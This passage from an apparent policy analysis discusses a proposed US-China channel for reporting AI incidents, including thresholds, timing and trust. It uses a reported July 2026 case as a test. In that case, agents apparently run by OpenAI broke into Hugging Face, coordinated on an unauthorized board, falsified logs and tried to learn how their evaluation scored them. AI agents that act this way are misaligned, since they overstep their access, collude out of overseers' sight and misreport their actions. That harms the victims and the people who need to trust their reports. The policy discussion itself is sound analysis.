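The channel also needs staff who can understand the messages. Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the September talks, both mainly handle economic matters. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo suggests that technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions, which in the United States would probably mean CAISI. But an incident affecting nuclear command systems couldn't wait for a technical review. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says such news should quickly reach both leaders.

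Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. To clean up after a break-in, the victim needs to know which computers the AI entered, what it changed and how to remove it, but not how the developer trained the model. Even these details can be sensitive. If the AI got in through an unknown software flaw, a government that learned of the flaw could use it against others before anyone fixed it. The two sides would therefore need rules about what a recipient may do with a notice. If Beijing published one to embarrass Washington, Washington would probably stop sending them.

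### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it could be to give notice in time. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

Suppose the agents had instead broken into a Chinese company that hosts AI models, and everyone had found out on the same dates. That company would have known about the attack by 16 July and could have told the Chinese government. The US government would have had nothing to report until 20 July, unless its own investigators had traced the agents first. For at least four days, the Chinese government could have known about the attack while neither the US government nor the company responsible for the agents knew that an American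 model was behind it.

The evidence Chinese investigators found during those days would have looked a lot like a state operation. METR, an American AI evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. VOA, citing Reuters, says the agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, which Chinese investigators would have been unlikely to guess.

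Whether Washington would have owed Beijing a notice after 20 July depends on the threshold.

| Proposed trigger | Would the attack on a Chinese company count? |
|---|---|
| A threat to national security (American proposal, September) | Unclear, because the two governments might judge it differently |
| A serious incident involving a country's own models (Bessent) | Probably, but neither side has publicly defined "serious" |
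| An AI agent gaining unauthorized access in the other country (Triolo) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Only if the damage was large |

Even with a clear duty to give notice, the notice might have come too late. If OpenAI had waited 15 days, the limit in California's law, to tell the American government, it would have done so on 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack ended.

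In such a case, the first useful message would be a question. On 16 July, Beijing could have asked whether an American laboratory was running agents that might have done this. Washington could then have asked the few companies with such agents to search their records, and OpenAI might have found the answer sooner because it would have known where to look. Bessent has described a channel for reporting incidents involving a country's own models. That channel would also have to carry questions, and each government would need the power to get quick answers from its companies.

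A channel could also make silence look more suspicious. Suppose Beijing thinks a break-in by American agents is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and that Washington would never pass off an attack as an accident. If Washington promptly reports half its accidents, silence raises Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 67 percent. If it promptly reports nine in ten, the estimate rises to 91 percent. A more reliable channel would have made the days before 20 July more dangerous, because Beijing would have been more likely to mistake Washington's innocent silence for evidence of an attack. A brief reply saying that Washington was still checking would reduce this danger if Beijing believed it.

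Notices wouldn't always be believable. A government could launch a deliberate attack, use the channel to call it an accident, and falsify logs to make the lie harder to expose.

The phrase "its own models" also suits American developers better than Chinese ones. OpenAI can search the records of agents running on computers it controls. But if a criminal in a third country downloaded an open-weight Chinese model and its agents attacked an American hospital, the developer and Beijing might both be unaware of it. Washington could still blame Beijing for staying silent about a Chinese model.

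### Fears of giving something away

Many in Washington worry that the United States will lose its lead in AI if it talks to Beijing about the technology. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times before the May summit that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks on governing AI because they saw a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to speed up to win. According to the newspaper, China has often won concessions by presenting itself as the weaker side. Washington came to believe that earlier agreements on trade and cybersecurity had put American companies at a disadvantage. Remler wants the administration to keep its expectations realistic and put American interests first.

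These fears apply more to an agreement limiting AI than to a promise to report accidents, which wouldn't slow any American laboratory. The skeptics are right that the United States might reveal more than China at first, since most of the serious incidents made public in 2026 involved American companies. But the United States would also benefit from reporting its accidents, because doing so could prevent retaliation.

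Chinese officials and state media have objected less to dialogue than to the policies that accompany it. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published two days after Bessent's speech, accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. The next day, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for more dialogue on AI and criticized treating too many issues as security or political matters, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). If Sullivan is right that Beijing sees American limits as a trap, Beijing may have found the incident channel easier to accept because it limits nobody's AI. The chip rules that Washington issued just before the Shenzhen meeting probably did little to ease that suspicion.

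Supporters in both countries see the channel as a modest beginning. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Sun's center at Tsinghua, warns that governments may find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. She favors better communication about major incidents and joint discussion of how to test AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is to discuss how each country sees the risks. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more doubtful. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, but he believes talking could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

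The Geneva talks stalled quickly and the next administration did not take them up, which is a reason for caution about the new dialogue. The new dialogue has the advantage that officials prepare for it through the regular trade talks, so they can meet often. But a serious quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks too, perhaps when the two countries most needed to explain an accident.

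### No measure of progress

A channel for reporting accidents doesn't show either country how far the other has got with AI. A notice might reveal that a system had done something alarming, which would set a minimum for what its developer could build. It wouldn't show whether the developer had a much better system that had never escaped, or how close the developer was to superintelligence. A country that sent no notices might be far behind, ahead and very careful, or hiding its accidents.

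If the two sides share their testing methods but not their results, the exchange Bessent expects also wouldn't reveal whether a laboratory in the other country had slowed down. Washington and Beijing would still have no agreed way to find out, and would have to monitor each other as they do now.
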